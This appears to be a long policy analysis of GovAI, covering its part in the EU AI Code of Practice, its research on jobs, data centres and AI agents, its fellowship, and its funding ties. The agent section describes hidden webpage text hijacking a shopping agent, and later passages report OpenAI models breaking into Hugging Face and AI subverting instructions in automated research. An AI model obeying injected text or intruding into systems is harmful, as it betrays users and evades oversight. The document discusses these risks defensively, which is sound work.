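The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code from September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on the drafts, while independent experts wrote them and led four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing severe risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal risk management and governance.

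Anderljung and Anka Reuel of Stanford University were vice-chairs of the group on internal governance under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Anderljung served as an individual expert, not as GovAI's delegate, and his appointment did not give GovAI a vote on the text. GovAI lists the post among its own policy work, which is fair if it means he drew on its research.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and more than two months late. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute. A developer that signs has to:

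1. Write a safety framework and keep it up to date.
2. Assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and not go ahead if the risk is higher.
4. Protect the model against misuse and theft.
5. Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally before release.
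6. Report serious incidents, within between two and 15 days depending on the harm.

### Pressure on the drafters

The third draft of the code, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess to a list of risks that they should consider. Civil-society groups and some members of the European Parliament objected that this weakened the protection of fundamental rights. The final version still requires companies to consider these rights when they look for further risks, but gives them more freedom to conclude that a problem is not serious enough to count.

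Companies objected to compulsory tests by outside evaluators, among other things. The final Code keeps these tests but allows exceptions, for instance when a developer can show that its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against the influence of business lobbying, complained that the developers had privileged access. They had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. The Commission had announced the workshops at the start, explaining that the Code was for these companies. That is a good reason to consult them, since they know best which tests are practical, but it is less clear why civil-society groups could not have had comparable meetings.

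### Signs of GovAI's work in the Code

The best evidence of influence is in the part of the Code that Anderljung's group worked on. It requires a company to assign four responsibilities: managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, independently checking that it is adequate, and overseeing it all at board level. The Code gives a head of internal audit as an example of who could do the independent check. This arrangement is very close to Schuett's three lines of defence from 2022. Reuel had also written a paper with Schuett on ethics boards.

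The match is specific, the dates fit, and one of Schuett's colleagues helped lead the drafting. This is stronger evidence than GovAI has for any of its British work, but it is not proof. The three lines are standard in banking, so anyone in the group who knew financial regulation could have suggested them. Schaake or the AI Office could settle the question by saying where the passage came from.

There is less evidence of GovAI's influence on the AI Act itself. GovAI says its 2023 report on open-source models was cited in the negotiations, but does not identify any provision that changed as a result. It also reports that Alan Chan, another GovAI researcher, has since begun to engage with a separate EU code on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

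GovAI also expected much of its risk management research in 2026 to be about how companies can comply with new laws, including the EU's. One of its senior staff helped to draft the Code, so GovAI can explain it well but may find it harder to criticise.

### Signatures and enforcement

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

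The duties took effect that month, but under the Act the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From then on it could demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

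## Research on jobs, data centres and AI agents

GovAI advised policymakers in London and Brussels mostly on controlling frontier models. In 2025 it also did more work for American policymakers, much of it about jobs and data centres. GovAI reported that its research covered more topics that year than before, and it planned to add four in 2026: automated AI research, the use of AI by governments and armed forces, society's resilience to harm from AI, and AI's contribution to innovation and growth.

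In its report, GovAI links only part of this work to demand from Washington. It hired two researchers to work on American policy and presents its studies of jobs and data centres as ways to inform US officials, but it does not name a US agency that asked for them. The clearest sign of demand is the AI Action Plan, in which the US government told the Department of Labor to improve how it measures AI's effects on work. GovAI researchers then published advice on how the department could do so. GovAI's interest in jobs also has earlier origins, since its economic studies build on a 2023 paper co-written by Sam Manning, now one of its researchers.

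### What it means for a job to be exposed

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a paper by a team led by OpenAI researchers, counts a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. People and a language model judged this from short task descriptions in an American government database of occupations.

In *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (2025), Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues used the scores to compare companies. For each firm, they averaged the share of exposed tasks across occupations, weighted by the number of people in each. If half of a firm's staff are clerks with 40 per cent of their tasks exposed, and the other half are drivers with 10 per cent, the firm's exposure is 25 per cent. Firms with more technology workers tended to score higher.

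Across 7,894 listed American firms, an average of 17 per cent of tasks were exposed to language models directly. The figure rises to 47 per cent if firms partly build the models into the software their staff use:

17 + (0.5 × 60) = 47

A model could speed up the tasks in the 60 per cent only with such software. Labaschin and colleagues count half of these tasks to represent partial integration, which gives the figure of 47 per cent. Full integration would raise it to 77 per cent. The 47 per cent therefore depends on an assumption about software and does not measure what firms have installed.

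People still do exposed tasks, though AI may speed them up. If all tasks took equally long and AI halved the time for 47 per cent of them, a worker would save just under a quarter of the working week. The employer could then cut jobs, produce more with the same staff, or perhaps hire more people if lower prices brought in enough customers. Exposure scores do not show which of these will happen, or whether a firm will buy the software at all.

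The scores are also shaky. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) criticise policy studies for still relying on judgements about what a model could do in early 2023. When other researchers repeated the scoring with three newer models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Another study found that a combination of exposure measures predicted unemployment risk better than any single measure, but that combination alone explained only about 30 per cent of the variation between occupations. The study of firms has all these weaknesses and also assumes that an accountant does the same work at a bank as at a building company.

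### A trial with law students

A randomised trial gives better evidence of what AI does to a particular kind of work. For *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools on law students in autumn 2024. The tools were o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources and bases its answers on them.

Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each completed six assignments, two without AI and two with each of two AI tools. The researchers randomly decided which students used which tool for which task, so stronger students could not choose the better tool. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes the assignments as typical work for a lawyer in the first or second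 year of practice, such as an email to a client, a memo for a partner and a non-disclosure agreement. Graders scored the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism without knowing who had used AI.

The table shows the working paper's results, as reported in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025).

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
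|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four of the six tasks | 10–28 per cent higher | 8–15 per cent higher |
| Time taken, on five tasks | 12–28 per cent less | 14–37 per cent less |
| Productivity, on five tasks | 34–140 per cent higher | 38–115 per cent higher |
| Hallucinations (false statements made up by the AI) | 11 | 3 |

GovAI's annual report quotes the range of 34 to 140 per cent. The 2026 journal version gives 50 to 130 per cent for the two tools together.

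Someone who needs 28 per cent less time can do about 39 per cent more work in an hour, so neither range means that students worked twice as fast. Including a 28 per cent rise in quality brings the gain to 78 per cent, still far below 140 per cent. The productivity measure probably averages each student's score per minute, which would give heavy weight to the few who finished very quickly. The separate figures for time and quality are easier to interpret.

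Most of the quality gains were in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, which matters because a polished memo that cites an invented case could harm a client more than a clumsy but accurate one, even if its average score is higher.

Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and the maker of Vincent AI gave the students free access but no money, according to the funding statement in Schwarcz and colleagues' article.

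Today's models are much stronger than o1-preview, so the trial may understate what AI can now do for a junior lawyer. The trial measured how well students worked with AI. To learn how many of them a law firm would still hire, researchers need data on hiring and pay across the economy. Better official statistics, the subject of GovAI's advice to the Department of Labor, would therefore be more useful than another exposure score. GovAI planned further work in 2026 on tracking the labour market and on what helps workers recover from disruption.

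### The cost of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates

American technology companies have been planning data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and one possible reason is that building there is cheaper. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* tests this by estimating the cost of building and running the same hypothetical 100-megawatt centre in the UAE and in the United States. The two totals were about the same.

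Compared with the UAE, the United States has cheaper energy, a more suitable natural environment and an established data centre industry. Its main disadvantages are higher construction costs and slow permits. If the estimates are right, companies must have other reasons for choosing the UAE, such as subsidies, a hope that costs in the UAE will fall, protection against delays in the United States, or business that an investment might bring. The last reason fits the agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE, 50 times the size of GovAI's example. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* quotes the White House as saying that the UAE would also invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large.

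GovAI called its estimates provisional because public data were scarce and nobody had yet built a centre of that size in the UAE. The model also leaves out differences in how long large centres wait for a grid connection, which is a serious omission. *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, treats getting power quickly as more important than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value.

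A gap that large could easily decide a comparison when other costs are nearly equal. The gap may be small in this case, since the Carnegie Endowment ranks both countries at the top largely because big projects move fastest there. Real figures may soon replace some of the estimates. As of May 2026, the first 200 megawatts of the UAE campus were due to start operating soon, according to Mujtaba's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

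### An AI agent buys a laptop

An AI agent is a system that can plan and take actions, such as buying something online. Developers can train an agent to behave well, but a shop dealing with it still needs to know who will pay if something goes wrong. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agent to address such problems. They compare training an agent to teaching people to drive, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras.

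Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to buy a laptop for less than $800. The shop first needs to know who is responsible for the order. A login service could confirm her identity and link it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep her name from the shop and reveal it only in a legal dispute.

The agent would also carry an ID, like the registration number on an aircraft. The ID would belong to this running copy of the model, since thousands of other customers may use the same model with different instructions. If the agent created helpers to compare prices, their activity could be traced back to it. The ID could also link to certificates, such as one stating that the agent deletes card details after use. These certificates are only as reliable as the organisation issuing them. TRUSTe, an earlier scheme for certifying website privacy, often failed to make the checks it promised, and one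 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

The next group of tools shapes the purchase. The shop could give agents a separate channel from the website that people use. If malicious instructions began to spread between agents, it could close that channel and keep serving human customers. On the buyer's side, an oversight layer would watch for unusual actions. If the agent tried to pay $1,400 or send money to an unknown account, the system would pause the payment until the woman approved it. This works only if she reads the warnings, and people who get too many tend to ignore them. An escrow service could hold her money until the laptop arrived.

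If hidden text on a seller's page hijacked the agent and made it order ten laptops, the shop's own agent could report the incident with the ID of the buyer's agent, so that others could look for the same attack. The bank could then reverse the payment and the shop could cancel the order, which Chan and colleagues call a rollback. A rollback can't undo the harm if the agent has already given a home address to a thief. Easy refunds could also make users and developers less careful, so the paper suggests offering them through insurance, with customers paying premiums and a share of the loss.

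Oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few companies adopt them, but an ID only works if the shop can read it. Large companies might gain by making their systems incompatible with those of smaller rivals. A bad standard can also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. For example, the system that directs internet traffic accepted false routes, which let a Pakistani internet provider accidentally take YouTube down worldwide in 2008 while trying to block it at home. Networks have been slow to adopt a safer version.

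IDs also make it easier to watch people. Records that help an investigator trace a fraud could also expose a whistleblower or show criminals which agents are worth attacking. Chan had worked on this trade-off in two 2024 papers, *IDs for AI Systems* and *Visibility into AI Agents*, on how to give outsiders more information about the use of agents.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Chan and colleagues and finds the most agreement on attribution, which increasingly relies on identity credentials made for agents. Tools for detecting and repairing harm are less mature, which is a large gap because the worst agents will not identify themselves honestly. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026 did not use an interface meant for agents.

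### Automated AI research and military drones

Agents also do a growing share of the work of building new AI. In Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, GovAI researchers ask how outsiders and the companies themselves could tell how far this has gone and whether people still understand the work. Their central idea is an oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

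If agents produce three times as much code and the company keeps the same number of reviewers, the gap will probably grow. It could shrink if AI made fewer mistakes than people or helped people find mistakes. The paper proposes 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many of its errors escape review, and how often it tries to subvert its instructions. Some are commercially sensitive, so companies could report them to governments in confidence.

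*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the measures do not come with a limit at which a company should slow down, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported similar figures, also without limits. Given the dates, GovAI could have influenced those reports, but a company automating its research has its own reasons to measure productivity.

By November 2026 GovAI had also published work on an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months. Another study is about when and how general-purpose AI could let autonomous drones operate where an enemy is trying to stop them. Dafoe had already listed autonomous weapons as a danger in 2018.

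### Whether the agenda has become too broad

A wider agenda can make GovAI more useful to officials, who deal with jobs and power supplies as well as pandemics. An official who finds its work on jobs reliable may also listen to it about biological weapons, though GovAI has not given an example of this in Washington. Its experience in London is not encouraging, since it had good access to ministers but did not persuade them to regulate frontier AI.

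The topics are also connected. Chan and colleagues warn that automated research could speed up AI so much that workers lose their jobs faster than they can retrain. An institute that studies only catastrophes or only the labour market might miss this risk.

The worry about lost focus is still reasonable. Of the five publications GovAI highlighted in its report for 2025, only Righetti's study of bioterrorism was mainly about a severe risk. The others covered agents, public opinion, jobs exposed to AI and the UAE. This selection overstates the change, because the same report describes much other work on safety frameworks and dangerous capabilities. GovAI's research team also grew from 11 to 17 people that year, so it could take up new subjects without moving researchers off old ones. But each new post could have gone to someone working on severe risks, and GovAI wants a larger share of its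 research to suit American policymakers, whose priorities may differ.

The case for GovAI widening its research is strongest for automated research and agents, where it can use what it already knows about AI companies and their safeguards. It is weakest for the data centre comparison, because many consultancies and think tanks can estimate building costs, and the Carnegie Endowment covered the delays that GovAI left out. Far fewer groups can work out what a model's score on a virology test means for the risk of an epidemic.

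## The fellowship and where its participants go

Few groups can do that kind of analysis, partly because few people are trained for it. GovAI argues in its annual reports that governments and AI companies are making important decisions without enough staff or expertise, and it tries to ease the shortage by training people. Its main programme is the three-month Seasonal Fellowship. It also offers one-year research posts and runs a part-time course for people who already work in policy.

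### Three months on one project

The fellowship started with four people and, by GovAI's own account, "very little structure". It is much more organised now. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, applicants for that year's summer research places in London first sent in written answers, and those who got through took an automated test of about 20 minutes. The next stages were a paid work test and an interview. GovAI had no strict degree requirements, but expected most strong candidates to have relevant graduate study or work experience. It looked for clear reasoning, useful expertise, good judgement about which research is worth doing, and "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance".

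Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI or its network. Fellows explore the field for two weeks before choosing a project, which may become a paper, a report or an opinion article. Calvin Duff, a fellow in early 2026, studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. Fellows also attend seminars, question visiting experts, comment on each other's drafts and get advice on what to do next. The 2026 summer researchers each received £12,000 and help with travel costs.

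In 2026 GovAI added a track for people who do not want to be researchers. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* says that the field particularly needs managers, communications and operations staff, and people who can deal with policymakers. These fellows work on projects suggested by GovAI or by partners such as the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. The Washington fellowship began in October 2025. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* says that its fellows also do a supervised project, but concentrate on American policy.

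### 18,000 applications

| Year | Fellows | Applications | Fellows as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | – | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 3.6 per cent |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 0.37 per cent |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 0.45 per cent |

The figure of 81 comes from the main text of GovAI's report for 2025. The director's note in the same report gives 74, which would make the share 0.41 per cent.

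These admission rates are rough, because people apply months before they start. Applications for summer 2027, for example, closed in November 2026. If everyone who applied in 2024 wanted a place in 2025, the rate for 2025 was 0.84 per cent, almost twice the figure in the table.

A low acceptance rate is also weak evidence of how good the fellows or the fellowship are. Applications rose more than 14-fold in 2024, and it is unclear from the totals how many applicants were qualified or how many applied more than once. Even at five minutes each, 18,000 applications would take 1,500 hours to read. Much therefore depends on the quick first sift, when it is easiest to miss a good candidate with an unusual background.

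GovAI hosted 36 fellows in its London cohort from January to April 2026, as many as in all of 2024, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). It planned to host around 100 fellows in 2026, with simultaneous summer cohorts in London and Washington.

### Scholars, secondments and an evening course

A Research Scholar spends a year at GovAI and has more freedom than a fellow. Scholars can do research, advise policymakers or start a new project. GovAI had 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and hoped for 18 to 20 in 2026. Some spend part of the year on secondment to a government department or to the OECD, where two people from GovAI supported the unit that studies long-term trends.

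Some scholars stay on as Research Fellows. Despite the title, these are staff researchers on two-year contracts, not participants in the fellowship. Sophie Williams, who led the study of how companies respond to less careful rivals, is one. John Halstead was another, and went on to lead GovAI's threat-modelling team.

The Policy Program is for people who cannot leave their jobs. GovAI tried an eight-week version in 2023 and ran a twelve-week one in 2025, which 16 people completed. In a survey afterwards, 90 per cent of respondents said they would strongly recommend it. Since 90 per cent of 16 is 14.4, either GovAI rounded the figure or some people did not answer.

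The autumn 2026 course was free and took five hours a week, three for reading and two for evening sessions. GovAI opened it to staff of Congress and the executive branch, including interns and military personnel, and to think-tank researchers. The case for this course is simpler than the case for the fellowship because its participants already have relevant jobs and can use what they learn immediately. Whether they do is unknown, because a survey about recommending the course does not measure what people do at work.

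### Where fellows go

According to GovAI, about 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. The table lists the destinations GovAI has named.

| Fellows | Governments | Think tanks and non-profits | Companies and industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
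| Up to early 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Now Institute, RAND | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2024 | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; EU AI Office; US Department of Commerce | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, Safe AI Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |

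Scholars have gone to similar places. In 2024 they moved to the EU AI Office, the think tank Demos and Google DeepMind, and in 2025 to the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft.

The lists show that GovAI's alumni can get jobs at important institutions, but not how many went to each. The US Department of Commerce, for example, would appear in the table even if only one alumnus worked there.

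GovAI calls Lennart Heim, whose work on compute thresholds and cloud providers came up earlier, "an advertisement for our talent development efforts", and says he became a leading figure in the field in just two years. He joined as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then got a staff post. Lawfare's *Lennart Heim* describes him at that stage as leading GovAI's work on compute governance. He then moved to RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government, but kept a link to GovAI as an adjunct fellow. According to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*, he leads research on compute at RAND and is a professor at its graduate school.

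GovAI gave Heim time, colleagues and a reason for officials to read his papers, which plausibly helped him. His career is a good advertisement for GovAI, but GovAI chose the example because he did so well. He also began working on compute shortly before governments became interested in it, and someone with his ability might have found another way into the field.

### Whether the fellowship made the difference

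In GovAI's first comprehensive survey of former participants, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50 per cent. The second figure is hard to interpret because impact has no agreed unit and nobody can observe the career they would have had otherwise. People who are doing well may also be more willing to answer. For example, if only half the alumni replied and the rest gained nothing, the average gain across all alumni would be six months.

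The figure of 60 per cent is better, because others can check whether someone has a job. But it doesn't show how many of those people would have had such a job without the fellowship. That number is likely to be high, because GovAI picks people who already want to work on AI governance and who do well on a test of the work. Duff, for example, had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office before his fellowship, so he did not need GovAI to start a career in policy, though he might still have needed help to move into AI.

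About 60 per cent of the 81 fellows in 2025 would be roughly 49 people. If two-thirds of them would have found similar work without GovAI, the fellowship made the difference for about 16, but if nine-tenths would have, it made the difference for about five. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth.

The best outside evidence comes from Christopher Clay, who went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. His *Where do AI safety fellows go* estimates that about 80 per cent of alumni still worked in AI safety. This is compatible with GovAI's lower figure, since AI safety is broader than AI governance. Clay warns that he made the estimate quickly, relying partly on AI tools and partly on his own judgement of what counted.

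He also thinks that only a third to a half of alumni mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it, as a commenter on his post suggested. If he found half of all alumni and 80 per cent of those were still in the field, the true share could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. His coverage of GovAI looks better, since he found 118 of its alumni and GovAI reported 153 fellows from 2022 to 2025.

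Of those 118, 24 had done at least one other fellowship, before or after GovAI's, which can lead to double counting. *Alumni outcomes*, from the fellowship programme ERA, features Claire Dennis, who was an ERA fellow, then a Research Scholar at GovAI, and now works at Microsoft. GovAI also lists Microsoft as a destination for its scholars. Both programmes may have helped her, but a donor who adds up their results would count her career twice.

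### A study that could settle it

GovAI could find out much more by using a lottery for some of its places. It would admit the strongest finalists as usual, then choose at random among those it found hard to separate. A year later, and again after three years, it would compare the jobs of the winners and losers. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, is roughly:

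n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the share of winners who end up in AI governance and q is the share of losers who do. If p were 60 per cent and q were 40 per cent, GovAI would need about 95 people in each group, which would take a little over three years with 30 lottery places a year. If q were 50 per cent instead, it would need about 385 in each group, or roughly 13 years. A lottery could therefore detect a large effect fairly soon but might miss a modest one.

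GovAI could start a cheaper study now by comparing the careers of finalists who narrowly missed a place with those of fellows who narrowly got one. It already has the rejected finalists' work-test results and a database of its alumni's careers, so it would need to look up what the rejected finalists did next. The two groups would differ, but far less than fellows differ from the general public. Many of the rejected finalists will have joined another fellowship, so the comparison would show how much GovAI adds beyond the next best option, which is the more useful thing for a donor choosing between programmes to know.

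Neither study would account for competition for jobs. If an institute has one vacancy and a fellow gets it ahead of a rejected finalist, the fellowship appears to work even though the field has gained nobody. This matters less if employers have trouble filling their posts. GovAI reported in 2024 that there were more openings in AI governance than ever, but applications to its fellowship have also risen steeply. Researchers could ask employers whether they would have filled the post otherwise, and with whom.

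The programme's value depends partly on how many people it adds to the field. At £12,000 each, stipends for 100 fellows cost £1.2 million, not counting offices or supervisors' time. That is £60,000 per additional person if the fellowship adds 20, and £240,000 if it adds five.

### Jobs inside AI companies

GovAI counts a job at Google DeepMind or Anthropic as a success because these companies decide which tests to run, what to put in a safety framework and when to release a model. Most countries have no law that makes these decisions for them. Employees also see results that the companies never publish, and they can put pressure on their employers. In 2026 about 1,337 people at the major Western AI companies, some of them senior, asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter. A petition gives its signers no control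 over releases, but officials find it harder to dismiss one from people who build the models.

But charitable donors pay for the fellowship, and AI companies can afford to train their own staff and seem to have little trouble attracting people. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, describes PhD students who cannot wait to join a frontier developer because they think academic research has become meaningless. He disagrees, and these are technical students, but governments face the same competition for anyone who understands AI. Each former fellow who joins a company leaves regulators with one fewer candidate. Regulators' staff who hope to join a company later also have a reason not to annoy it. GovAI's researchers recognised this danger in 2023, when they suggested a waiting period for officials moving between regulators and companies. Some of GovAI's senior staff have since joined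 AI companies.

The case for working at an AI company depends heavily on the role. Someone who writes a safety framework or tests models for dangerous capabilities may prevent a bad decision, while someone who promotes the company's position to legislators may make one more likely. Other roles are harder to classify. Former participants founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for frontier developers and training environments, the practice tasks that models learn from by trial and error. Those environments could make models safer, more capable or both. With its new careers database, GovAI should be able to publish how many alumni work at AI companies and in what kind of role, without naming anyone.

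A related worry is that the field will end up with one outlook. Fellows attend the same seminars, learn from supervisors in the same network and later hire each other. Clay found 13 direct moves between GovAI and ERA alone, counting both directions. But about four-fifths of the GovAI alumni he found had done no other fellowship. Alumni also go to varied organisations, including the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the power of technology companies, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the American right. GovAI says it wants a range of political views in its Washington courses.

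Republicans and Democrats who have chosen careers in AI governance may still agree that advanced AI is coming soon and that its largest risks deserve priority. Someone who doubts this has less reason to apply and may find it harder to show the commitment GovAI looks for. GovAI could easily test those assumptions by inviting a few well-qualified sceptics to supervise or teach.

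## Ties to AI companies and funders

Fellows who join an AI company normally do so after leaving GovAI, but some of GovAI's leaders and advisers held posts there and at an AI company or funder at the same time.

| Person | Post at GovAI | Post elsewhere | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | President and chair of the advisory board | Head of a governance team at DeepMind | 2021 to 2024 |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Advisory board | Directors of OpenAI | GovAI's relaunch to November 2023 |
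| Ajeya Cotra | Advisory board | Programme officer at Open Philanthropy | GovAI's relaunch to 2024 |

Dafoe worked on AI governance at both GovAI and DeepMind. At DeepMind he led a team on long-term AI strategy and governance, and by 2024 he was the company's director of frontier safety and governance. During those years GovAI was working out what companies like DeepMind should do before they release a model, and whether they should need a licence.

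Toner and McCauley were outside directors of OpenAI. In November 2023 they voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and they left the board when he returned, so they seem unlikely to protect the company's interests at GovAI. However, Schuett's paper on internal audit uses the Altman affair as an example and relies partly on what OpenAI's directors reportedly felt, and two of those directors, Toner and McCauley, were advising his employer. His case for auditors does not depend on who was right about Altman, but a reader weighing the example would want to know about the connection.

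Senior staff have also moved to AI companies. According to GovAI, Anne le Roux, its head of partnerships, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Emma Bluemke, who had built up the fellowship, joined Anthropic about a year later. Jade Leung worked at GovAI and then at OpenAI before she joined the British government. Before joining GovAI, Sam Manning did research at OpenAI and Schuett was an intern at Google DeepMind.

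A researcher on a one-year contract can see from these moves that AI companies are likely future employers, and so has a reason not to annoy them, even if nobody at GovAI ever asks for a softer conclusion.

Employees of AI companies also co-wrote several of GovAI's best-known papers, including one that argues for regulating frontier AI and one that compares international institutions. Since 2024 GovAI has given some companies feedback on their safety frameworks. GovAI does not name these companies, so readers of its published criticism of a framework cannot tell whether its researchers had also advised on it, which would be a conflict of interest.

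### The objection of 2021 and GovAI's rules

When GovAI announced in 2021 that Dafoe would co-lead it from DeepMind, one reader asked online how he could do this while GovAI studied the regulation of AI companies. New rules could affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. GovAI's research agenda included the question of which legal tools a government could use to take control of an AI company. The reader first said that the law obliged Alphabet to maximise its share price and later withdrew the claim, but the objection does not depend on that claim, because employees have reasons to protect their employer whatever company law requires.

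GovAI answered that its policy work had been cautious and had rarely taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. This was only partly reassuring, because a group might avoid such positions because of its close ties to companies. GovAI also expected staff with a clear conflict of interest to stay out of related decisions, and gave the example of a ranking of how responsibly AI companies were behaving.

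The rules it then published go a little further. GovAI asks anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the decision. People with a strong conflict should also not offer opinions or do anything else that could bias the result. For example, if GovAI had been deciding in 2023 whether to release a paper proposing licences for companies like DeepMind, and had classed Dafoe's conflict as strong, he could not have taken part in the decision or commented on the draft.

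The rules do not specify who decides how strong a conflict of interest is, and GovAI's annual reports do not mention any recusals. Recusal also helps only with questions that somebody has raised, so it makes no difference if a junior researcher never proposes a project because the president works for the company it would criticise.

On 31 May 2026 the published policy still named Dafoe as chair of the advisory board and Effective Ventures as GovAI's fiscal sponsor, though both arrangements had ended in 2024. GovAI may follow newer rules internally, but outsiders can't hold it to rules they haven't seen. The lapse is awkward because GovAI advises AI companies to publish their safety policies and let outsiders check their compliance.

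### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI up to February 2025, worth $13.0 million in total. Those made from 2023 onwards total $9.9 million, about 45 per cent of the $21.9 million GovAI spent from 2023 to 2025. Any grants made later in 2025 would raise that share. GovAI depended more on Open Philanthropy in its early years. According to the EA Forum entry on GovAI, by July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of the combined sum.

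If Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had paid for 45 per cent of GovAI's 2025 budget and then withdrawn, GovAI would have had about $6.5 million left, slightly more than it spent in 2024. GovAI could survive on this, but its staff and offices would cost almost twice as much.

The fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Anthropic named Moskovitz among the investors in its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the round.

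The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has funded GovAI, also invested in that round. According to Anthropic, it invested again in the next round, alongside Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Three of GovAI's institutional funders therefore had direct or indirect links to Anthropic's early investors. GovAI's published policy names these funders but does not mention the links. The investors may have sold their shares since, and investors who give to charity do not necessarily do so to protect their investments.

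Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). He is married to Daniela Amodei, and le Roux became her chief of staff. He was no longer running the grantmaker when he led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which GovAI researchers then publicly assessed. Their assessment was fairly favourable, but they gave reasons that readers can check.

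### Influence without instructions

There is no public evidence that any funder has told GovAI what to write. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that companies should not necessarily regulate themselves. As evidence of what such funding can do, Smith cites Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving and was one of the groups that investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor, so that investigation is weak evidence of whether Coefficient Giving would support work that hurt Anthropic.

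A funder can shape a field without giving anyone instructions. Suppose two institutes each start with a budget of $1 million a year. Donors who share the outlook of one increase its budget by 40 per cent a year, while the other's grows by 10 per cent. After five years, the first has a budget of $5.4 million and the second $1.6 million. The favoured institute then has 77 per cent of their combined budget, even though no researcher at either has changed their conclusions.

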